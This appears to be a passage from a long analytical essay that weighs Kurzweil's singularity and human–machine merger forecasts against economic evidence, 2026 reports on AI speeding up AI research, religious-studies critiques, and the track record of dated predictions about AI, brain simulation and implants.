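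Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book. He had already answered the complexity objection in a 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, arguing that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. The transhumanist Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can simulate a brain without understanding it if scanners can record it in enough detail.

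Allen and Greaves were wrong about AI. Developers took the third route, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without a scientific theory of human cognition. Nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work, but they are still useful and have kept improving.

The complexity brake is a much better objection to the merger, because a device that extends someone's thinking has to work with that person's brain. Kurzweil's point about the genome does little to answer this objection, because the genome contains instructions for growing a brain but not the connections a particular person has formed over 40 years. Cannon's answer is also incomplete, since a scan alone does not show how each part behaves.

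Engineers can, without any theory of movement, build a brain–computer interface that steers a cursor, and perhaps a brain could learn to use artificial layers of neocortex without anyone understanding how. But users can see at once whether a cursor went the right way. Nobody knows which signals would add a new level of abstract thought, or how a user would tell that they were the right ones.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

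According to Kurzweil's law, each advance makes the next one easier. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found the reverse in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity, which they defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity in chips had therefore fallen by nearly 7% a year. It had also fallen for crop yields and new medicines, and across the American economy it halved about every 13 years.

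These results are consistent with exponential improvement in computing but conflict with Kurzweil's explanation of it. On this account, the trend continued because companies kept hiring, and it would have slowed if they had stopped.

A defender of Kurzweil can answer that AI will supply the extra researchers. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the level of a technology and S the research effort, and suppose that A's percentage growth rate is proportional to S/A^β. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while the technology improved by 35%, so β is about 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.

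If AI systems do all the research and their number grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A/A^β, or A^(1 − β). If β is 0.2, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, so progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find, but if β is 3, it falls, and progress slows despite the new researchers. The model leaves out factories, experiments and electricity, so it probably overstates what AI researchers could contribute. Still, it suggests that chips are an unusually favourable case, and that Kurzweil is taking a risk when he generalises from them.

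The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) used the economists' finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which criticises Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires AI to keep improving AI at an accelerating rate until machines are far more intelligent than people. Chalmers's argument that this would happen assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad sees little reason to expect this to hold through many rounds of improvement, because good ideas get harder to find, one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and hardware approaches physical limits. He also argues that exponential increases in computing have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

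In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) gave a simple example of self-improvement that goes on forever but achieves little. If the first round makes a system 50% more intelligent and each later round adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … times the starting level, which never exceeds 2. Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving oneself. Neural networks, for example, had become much better at recognising speech but had not improved the methods that people used to train them. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and rejected only the idea of runaway self-improvement.

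Thorstad's point about chess depends on the choice of scale, a problem Walsh himself raises. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player's expected score is about ten times the weaker player's. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, and either rating or odds could be the right measure of ability. The points about bottlenecks and harder ideas do not have this problem, but they weaken the case for Good's intelligence explosion much more than the case for Kurzweil's forecast, because Kurzweil needs only ordinary exponential growth.

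### Does AI now speed up AI research?

When Walsh wrote, AI contributed little to its own development, so the dispute was mostly theoretical. By late 2026 the leading companies had measurements, but these do not agree.

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

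In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents, working unaided, succeeded 46% of the time in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A 46% success rate saves a great deal of labour, but people are still needed. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row and the chances of success were independent, agents would complete it only about 2% of the time.

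Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements could be true if the effect was new or if he was using the term loosely. But the October report deserves more weight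 because it rests on measurements, while his remark came in an interview.

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence that AI can find hard ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) cites the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

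One of the November results concerns linear programming, a standard method for planning production. Kurzweil had used it in his reply to Modis to show that software improves as well as hardware. Between 1988 and 2003 the time needed to solve one planning problem fell by a factor of 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms, all found by people, for about 43,000. In November 2026 an AI found an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades, and Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this among the two big open problems in optimisation. The new algorithm may not be faster in practice, but it is an example of AI improving the mathematics that computing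 relies on.

All this largely undermines Allen and Greaves's claim that AI must wait for a science of cognition. It also weakens Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving oneself, because AI research is now one of the tasks AI does.

The economists' objection still holds, because they measured progress per unit of research effort and AI agents add a huge amount of effort. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Progress at Anthropic could have doubled while research productivity, with the agents' work included, continued to fall. Nobody has refuted Thorstad either. A doubling of speed could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the result of a single large improvement in tools, and only later measurements can show which. Google DeepMind's reliance on people for most code changes is the kind of bottleneck he had in mind. However, his demand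 for strong evidence is easier to meet than it was in 2024, since there is now some direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development.

### Why faster AI need not bring a merger

None of this evidence concerns brains. A computer can check many mathematical proofs within hours, and a company can test a new training method in days or weeks. But researchers have to wait ten years to find out whether an implant still works safely after that long, however clever its designer was.

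Suppose, for illustration, that a new implant takes 15 years to reach ordinary patients, with five for design and ten for animal tests, operations on volunteers and follow-up. An AI that finished the design overnight would cut the total to about ten years, and a far more intelligent AI would not cut it further unless it could also shorten the tests. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, makes the same point about food and drugs. Moore's law doesn't apply to tomatoes, which take time to grow however fast farmers exchange information, and a drug that looks good on a computer still needs testing in living bodies.

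Kurzweil answers that biology is itself becoming an information technology. His best example is the cost of sequencing a human genome, which he says has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005. The same money therefore buys about 33,000 times as much sequencing, a bigger improvement than in computing. He also expects simulations to replace most clinical testing, and predicts that by the end of the 2020s they will produce in hours the evidence on safety and effectiveness that trials take years to gather.

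The genome figure is impressive, but sequencing is the part of biology most like computing, because a machine reads molecules outside the body and turns them into data. Replacing trials with simulations would help a great deal if it worked. For brain implants, though, a simulation would have to predict how living tissue reacts to a device over many years, and doctors would have no reason to trust it until someone had compared its predictions with results from real patients. Covid-19 vaccines show how much longer testing takes than design at present. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people.

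The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks more intelligence will help less than people expect, even with the design work. He argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of problems in chemistry and biology often grows much faster than their size, so a computer ten times as powerful may handle a problem only slightly larger. One of his examples, protein folding, is now less convincing because AI predicts the shapes of most proteins well. His other example, simulating how a drug behaves inside the body, remains largely unsolved and is closer to what the merger requires.

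The number of connections is a further problem. Kurzweil mentions a project by DARPA, the American military research agency, to build an interface that can record from a million neurons and stimulate 100,000. Going from one million neurons to the brain's 86 billion takes just over 16 doublings. If interfaces improved as fast as computing, doubling every 16 months, that would take about 22 years from the day the million-neuron device worked. Kurzweil's plan may not need every neuron, since he wants to connect only the upper ranges of the neocortex. But the 16-month figure comes from computers, and he would need a separate record of progress in interfaces to apply it here. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil himself wrote that you can extend an exponential trend only if you have checked that the methods to sustain it are available and will not run out.

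The futurist John Smart accepted the acceleration but rejected the merger in *Technology and Human Enhancement*, a 2006 response to Kurzweil. He praised Kurzweil's curves but saw nothing on the horizon that would take people beyond their natural limits, because biology seemed to him "far too frail, slow, complex, and well defended". He also thought that by the time we could improve our biology substantially, we probably wouldn't want to, since more interesting technology would exist outside our bodies. If he is right, faster progress in AI makes a merger less likely. A person who can get an answer from a separate machine has less reason to have surgery for it, and that reason weakens as the machine improves. Kurzweil would reply that people will want to become more intelligent themselves, not just consult a more intelligent machine. That may be true of many people, but the price of computing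 is not evidence of what they will want.

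## Is the singularity a religious myth in technical language?

Scholars of religion have found close parallels between apocalyptic writing and some forecasts of the singularity, especially those in which people upload their minds and live forever. The parallels help explain why the idea attracts people, but a forecast can resemble a religious promise and still come true. To discredit a forecast by this comparison, a critic must also show that its supporters would believe it whatever the evidence. That seems true of only some supporters.

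### Geraci's three features

The American scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he described three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought, which held that God would soon end the present world and replace it. He found the same features in popular science books about AI, especially those by Moravec and Kurzweil. The passages in the last column come from a later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

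| Feature | Early apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | Evil rules, and good people suffer | Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of dying |
| Hope for a new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter throughout the universe to become intelligent |
| Purified bodies to live in it | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine" |

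Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a fourth feature, a sharp division between a valuable mind and a defective body. They also find the same two-stage history. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a New Jerusalem. In Moravec's version, robots first give people an easy life of "comfortable tribalism", and minds later leave biology behind.

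The match is loosest on alienation. Two of Geraci's Jewish sources, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, date from the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, and their writers wanted God to right an injustice. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Cancer researchers also regret that people die, so alienation in this sense cannot distinguish apocalyptic thinkers from many others. The technological version also lacks a last judgement. In Revelation, God separates the saved from the damned, whereas Kurzweil's immortality does not depend on how people have behaved.

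The religious idea of purified bodies fits uploading well but fits implants poorly. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and Kurzweil's virtual neurons would also start as an addition to a living brain. The parallel is weaker still for AI on its own. Good's ultraintelligent machine would not give anyone a new body, and the preface to *Mind Children* describes a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change", which is not a form of salvation. The comparison with religion therefore applies much more to human–machine merger than to the arrival of superhuman AI.

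### The "rapture of the nerds"

Critics often call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as a book title in 2012. In popular evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when Jesus takes living believers up to meet him. Enthusiasts had made the same joke about themselves in an Extropian glossary, which defines the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" (quoted in Krüger, 2021, *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*).

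In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, who argued in 1970 that the last days would probably come within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948. Lindsey expected believers to rise into the air "without benefit of science, space suits, or interplanetary rockets" and receive bodies that never age. After seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of paradise, Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

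Like Lindsey's future, Kurzweil's arrives within a generation, goes through distinct stages, frees people from ageing and ends by transforming matter on a cosmic scale. But God brings about Lindsey's future from outside, at a time God chooses, and nobody could hasten it by building something. Cole-Turner considers the two views profoundly different despite these similarities.

One of his examples shows how little a shared phrase can mean. The pastor Rick Warren tells readers that each of them is "a work in progress", and Bostrom describes human nature in the same words. Warren is writing about moral character, which he expects God to complete in heaven, while Bostrom is writing about human abilities, which he expects people to improve with technology. Anyone who thinks people could be better might use the phrase.

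### Where the resemblance comes from

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that the religious language reflected a real historical cause. Christians began to connect the useful arts with redemption in the ninth century, he argued, and the hope of recovering humanity's lost divinity has inspired Western technology ever since. A reviewer for Metanexus suspected the reverse, that people who already wanted better technology justified it in religious terms because others might otherwise suspect them of worldliness or even magic.

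Inventors would write about God under either explanation, so pious quotations cannot decide between them. It would be more useful to know whether religious hopes changed what people built. Geraci's evidence gives Noble little support. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He concluded that most Western robotics research does not depend on those claims. Moravec's and Kurzweil's books had more influence outside the laboratory, where 30% of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one. Altman is a better example for Noble, because he wrote about wanting a merge before he co-founded a company to pursue one.

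Geraci also compared the West with Japan, where many people believe objects have a spirit. Shinto priests held ceremonies when early industrial robots arrived in factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature within them. In this tradition, a machine can be part of a sacred order without people having to leave their bodies. If technology alone produced the hope of uploading, that hope should be equally strong in both places. The contrast suggests that religion influences what people hope machines will do for them, though Geraci wants much more data.

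In *God in the Machine*, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn (2017) traced the idea through several writers. She found the word "transhuman" in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, at the point where Dante's flesh changes as he rises into heaven. In the late 19th century the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov argued that people would have to raise the dead themselves, through knowledge and shared labour. In 1949 the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed that a worldwide network of machines would allow human minds to join together, leading to what he called the Omega Point, at which humanity merges with God. His close friend Julian Huxley developed a version without God and called it transhumanism.

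The connection from Teilhard to transhumanism through Huxley is therefore quite direct, while the connection to Kurzweil depends more on resemblance. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs that run from matter through life, brains and technology to human–machine merger and finally an intelligent universe. Teilhard also started with matter, life and mind, and ended with a cosmic union. The similarity is striking, but anyone telling the whole history of the universe would probably start with matter and then life.

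Readers can assess Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without knowing anything about Teilhard, even though Krüger calls the opening sentence of Good's article, which is about human survival, a "prophetic confession".

### What the comparison leaves out

Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University, objects that Geraci has told this history as if race had no part in it. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali (2019) found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. Geraci describes the purified body as one stripped of its humanness, and refers to "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali asks who "we" are and whose body this is. Skin is one of the main markers of race, so a person without a human body would apparently have no race. Ali also draws on work arguing that colonial thought associated Europeans with reason and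 colonised peoples with the body, which would make the wish to be a pure mind less racially neutral than it looks.

He finds a second omission in Geraci's religious history, which does not identify the human enemy that the tradition often had. Joachim of Fiore, a 12th-century monk, divided history into three ages, and several historians trace later ideas of progress to him. Joachim also identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who recaptured Jerusalem from the crusaders, as an Antichrist. Christopher Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and wanted to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule.

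European thinkers once regarded themselves as fully human and other peoples as less than human. Ali argues that now that others contest this division, transhumanism draws a new one, between humans and transhumans, which keeps white Westerners on top. He presents this as partly explaining the movement's urgency.

Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism, and Ali seems right that race is missing from the earlier account. Ali's larger claim is harder to establish. The movement is mostly white, male and Western, as Ali points out, but many other groups in computing have been too, and membership alone does not show what the members want. The criticism matters to what a future with uploaded minds would be like, because posthumans might regard people who stayed human as inferior, but it does not bear directly on whether anyone will ever upload a mind.

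### Can a myth be true?

In *Technological Singularity*, Mareš (2026) calls the singularity a "cybercultural myth". He uses "myth" mainly for a story that gives a community meaning, rather than for a false belief. He follows the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, who saw myth as a living experience that connected ordinary life with the sacred. Mareš finds four elements of mythical stories in the singularity: a prophecy, a crisis of identity, a period of transformation and a moment of salvation. The story can end in paradise or catastrophe, and he thinks each version strengthens the other. He adds that the story can serve the interests of people who invest in the technology.

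Mareš writes that what matters is how the story works, not whether the singularity will occur. Yet his conclusion refers to the singularity's "unfulfillable promises", which is a claim about what will occur. His four elements (prediction, disruption, transformation and rescue) do not support that claim. A doctor who tells a patient that a transplant will end years of illness also offers all four, and the operation may succeed.

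The sociologist Vincent Mosco kept the two meanings apart more carefully in *The Digital Sublime* (2004), a study of people's hopes for the internet. "Sublime" here means the kind of awe people once felt at mountains and later at railways and electric light. Mosco showed that the telegraph, electricity and radio had inspired promises of peace and a united humanity. He thought that exposing these promises as false was not enough, because they also show what people want. He argued that such technologies had their greatest effects after people stopped being in awe of them. Electricity did not bring world peace, but it changed almost every home and factory. By analogy, AI could transform science and work even if it never makes anyone immortal.

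*About the "Singularity"* (2013), a blog post in The Kenyon Review, argues that anyone who asks whether Kurzweil's idea is true has misunderstood prophecy. It compares the singularity to science fiction, which can be wrong about the future but accurate about what its writers think of human beings. That is a good way to read a novel, but Kurzweil gives dates and quantities and wants people to rely on them, so readers are entitled to check them.

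Krüger makes a similar but milder mistake. He says that he is not assessing whether the singularity is feasible, then concludes that it is "a cultural rather than a technological idea". He has shown that it is a cultural idea, but it could also be a technological one. He is more cautious about calling it a religion. In *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* (2022), Perez and van Rijn review the German edition of his book *Virtual Immortality* and report that he rejects the label because the thinkers he studies are too varied and too focused on technology.

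### The debunking argument

Geraci considers his analysis important whether or not the predictions are plausible, but others use the religious comparison to dismiss the predictions. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) called the idea "the sort of church only an engineer could invent". It also said that belief in even mildly human-like AI "requires considerable delusion", though GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test seven years later.

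Written out in full, the argument that critics often leave implicit is roughly this:

1. The belief that people will merge with machines closely resembles religious belief in salvation.
2. The two resemble each other because both come from the wish to escape death.
3. So people believe in the merger because they wish for it.
4. So the merger will not happen.

The last step commits the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of examining the reasons for it. Step 3 is also hasty, since someone can want a thing and have good evidence that it is coming. Noble's own book contains counterexamples. It has chapters on the religious side of atomic weapons, space exploration and genetic engineering as well as AI, and atomic weapons work even though their chapter is called "Armageddon". Rockets also work, although Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a founder of rocket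 science, studied as a teenager in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked.

To repair the argument, a critic needs the extra premise that supporters would believe in the merger whatever the evidence. Even then, the argument shows only that their belief is no evidence either way. Suppose you think a merger has a 20% chance of happening by 2045, then learn that a certain engineer expects it. If she would be 90% likely to expect it when it was coming and 30% likely when it wasn't, her opinion should raise your estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If she would be 90% likely to expect it either way, your estimate should stay at 20%. The critic would still have to address any measurements she could offer.

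*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) comes close to supplying the extra premise. It argues that the singularity has no support from reason or observation, so its believers must be fideists, people who believe on faith alone. The claim about evidence is now much weaker for AI than it was in 2011, though it still has some force for uploading. And people who believe something on poor evidence may still be willing to give it up when better evidence arrives.

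### Would believers believe it anyway?

The extra premise seems true for some people. O'Gieblyn read Kurzweil a few years after losing her Christian faith, and was drawn to his book because it seemed to have science behind it. She later searched the Bible for signs of a technological revolution, which she attributes to "blind longing". Kurzweil has an obvious personal motive. O'Gieblyn describes a 2009 documentary in which he stands among boxes of his late father's letters and photographs and says that he plans to bring his father back. This motive is a good reason to check his arguments closely, but it does not show that he would ignore contrary evidence.

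Yudkowsky is the clearest counterexample. In 1996 he called reaching the singularity the "interim meaning of life", and a few years later he said he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet". By 2025 he had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody. He still expects superhuman AI but no longer expects it to save anyone, so a wish for salvation cannot explain why he expects it now.

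A critic could reply that he has only exchanged one version of the apocalyptic myth for another, since Mareš treats paradise and catastrophe as two versions of the same myth. But if hope and despair both count as signs of religious thinking, almost any belief a supporter could hold about superhuman AI would seem to count as well. No observation could then count against the critic's theory, which is the same fault that critics find in the singularity.

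Other transhumanists shared the hopes but did not accept the forecast. Mareš cites a discussion in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) in which eight authors, including Bostrom and More, questioned Vinge's idea of the singularity. Some doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen so fast, or thought economic and social forces would slow it.

People without these hopes were not necessarily better forecasters. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but nearly all thought this was centuries away. AI has since overtaken people at much intellectual work, so those estimates now look much too long.

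Individual cases cannot show how common wishful thinking is. Researchers have also looked for it statistically, by checking whether forecasters tend to predict that the singularity will happen within their own lifetimes.

### The engineers' reply

Supporters answer that their claims rest on engineering and could prove false. A writer in *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, insisted that the singularity "is NOT a Religion!" Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, partly agreed in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), accepting that the singularity is not in itself a religion but considering it compatible with religious views. Krüger also grants that Kurzweil and Moravec argue from trends that others can check, but he considers it circular for Vinge to claim that the singularity will happen if it can.

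Kurzweil's forecasts can fail, and some have, including his forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2023. But Lindsey's forecast could fail too, and he told readers to judge prophecies by their record. The 40 years he allowed ended around 1988 without a Rapture, yet novels based on his scheme later sold millions of copies. A forecast can therefore be testable even if its believers do not change their minds when it fails.

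Kurzweil has a better defence, which is that anyone can check his argument against measurements before the final date. The price of computing can be measured every year, and if it stopped falling, his argument would be seriously weakened long before 2045. Lindsey had only current events, which he could interpret to fit his predictions. This defence works better for computing than for the merger. It does not yet work for the awakening of the universe, because nobody has said what to measure in the meantime.

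Kurzweil does not always keep these parts separate. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that we need a new religion, and Geraci praises the honesty of such statements. O'Gieblyn, quoted in The Marginalian (2023), writes that "all the eternal questions have become engineering problems". If she is right, people can ask engineers for results in a way they could not ask prophets.

Critics can also argue on these terms. Thorstad objects to the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion and does not need to mention religion. The strength of his objections does not depend on whether Good took the idea from a religious source.

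## Have the dated predictions come true?

Forecasts about AI have done far better than forecasts about joining people to machines. Some dates for human-level or superhuman AI that once seemed wild now look roughly right, although most are still a few years away. People who promised a simulated human brain, a robot body for a living brain or a commercially available brain implant have missed nearly every deadline that has passed. Sceptics have a mixed record too, because many who doubted that humans would merge with machines also doubted the AI forecasts.

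### Dates for AI

The earliest date comes from Henry Adams, the historian who applied a law of coal production to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. An essay for the Hudson Institute credits him for the prediction and adds that ChatGPT arrived a few years before his date.

Adams doesn't deserve much credit for predicting that thought would reach its limit in 2025. He assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next phase would last about 17 years and the one after that about four, so thought would reach its limit around 1921. He got 2025 by extending the mechanical phase by a century. The answer also depends on the unit of time. In months, 300 years is 3,600, and the square root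 of that is 60, so the next phase would last five years instead of 17 and thought would reach its limit before the end of 1905.

In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century, but nobody did.

Vinge told a NASA symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was plainly not superhuman. Vinge also gave a wider range, 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended. No AI yet outdoes the best people at every kind of intellectual work, but after the mathematical results of 2026 it would be rash to rule one out by 2030. His two routes through augmented humans, brain–computer links and biological enhancement, have come nowhere near superhuman intelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*,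 Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, or by about 2033, and that date has not passed either.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, by which he expects a computer to pass the Turing test. In the 1980s he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000, for charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil (2002) explained the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

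The five-minute chats that Jones and Bergen arranged were much easier for a machine than that. The much longer Finnish games that Segersven and Henttonen ran are a better guide. The judges' final verdicts were close to guesswork, and 49% of the verdicts they gave during the games were right, leaving out the undecided. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) posted a question about the bet, gave AI an 85% chance of passing in time.

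Kurzweil now expects AI to do more by 2029 than pass the test. He told the podcast network TWiT in an interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was on track for the same year. His own definition is stricter and requires a system that can do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. A program could pass for human for two hours and still fall well short of that.

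### Dates for brains and implants

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission picked his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost the leadership in 2015.

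The project ran until September 2023 and spent roughly €600 million. It produced brain atlases, shared databases and computing tools that many researchers use, but no simulated human brain. In 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, which is the best comparison with the original promise. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons. Even if the project had fully succeeded, it would have simulated a generic brain rather than uploaded a particular person's mind.

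The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to make people immortal by 2045. He named its four stages after artificial bodies, or "avatars".

| Avatar | Due | What it would be | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015–2020 | A humanlike robot that a person controls by brain–computer interface | Paralysed volunteers have steered robotic arms in trials, but nobody uses a whole robot body this way in daily life |
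| B | 2020–2025 | A robot body that keeps a dying person's brain alive | Nobody has built one |
| C | 2030–2035 | An artificial brain that takes on a person's personality | Not yet due |
| D | 2040–2045 | A body like a hologram | Not yet due |

Failing to reach stage B does not rule out stage C, since an artificial brain would not need life support. But the same people chose all four dates, and the first two stages were supposed to be the easy ones, which makes the later dates harder to trust.

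Elon Musk's timetable for his brain-implant company, Neuralink, has held up somewhat better than Itskov's, because Neuralink has a device that works in people, although it arrived years late. In April 2017 Musk said that the company aimed to bring a product for people with severe brain injuries to market in about four years, and that people without disabilities might use one in eight to ten. Neuralink missed the first deadline, 2021, and first implanted a device in a person in January 2024, in a trial rather than as a product for sale. The second deadline falls between 2025 and 2027, and the company's trials have so far recruited people with serious disabilities.

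Kurzweil's dates for the merger are still in the future. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a lecture in which he again predicted that robots would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s and that a full merger would happen by 2045. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he thought AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but he did not bring the 2045 date forward.

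Kurzweil's forecasts about the body are better judged by one he has been making for a quarter of a century. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that on average they would stop getting closer to death. The programmer Dan Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029. In the 2025 lecture, the date was about 2032.

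Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes this date back by more than a year each year. He did at first, moving it 18 years in 15 years, but since 2016 he has moved it only three years in nine. The forecast had a weak basis from the start. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but Luu puts the annual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise comes from poorer countries catching up.

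Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for AI since 1999, so his AI forecast looks much steadier than his medical one. The comparison is slightly unfair because a forecaster has less reason to move a date that hasn't arrived.

### Why do Kurzweil's scores range from 7% to 86%?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked the 2009 list himself. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups together make up 86%, a figure he still quotes. Other people have reached very different results:

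| Judges | Predictions | True or roughly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Volunteers from the site Youtopia | The 2009 statements | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list covering several dates | 7% |

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised both assessments, the first by nine volunteers and the second by 34. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the first. Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a random order in which to assess them. Volunteers assessed as many as they liked, marking each on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 judgements, about three per statement. Of these, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly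 false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not decide on the rest. One volunteer marked all 172 statements, but giving every volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result.

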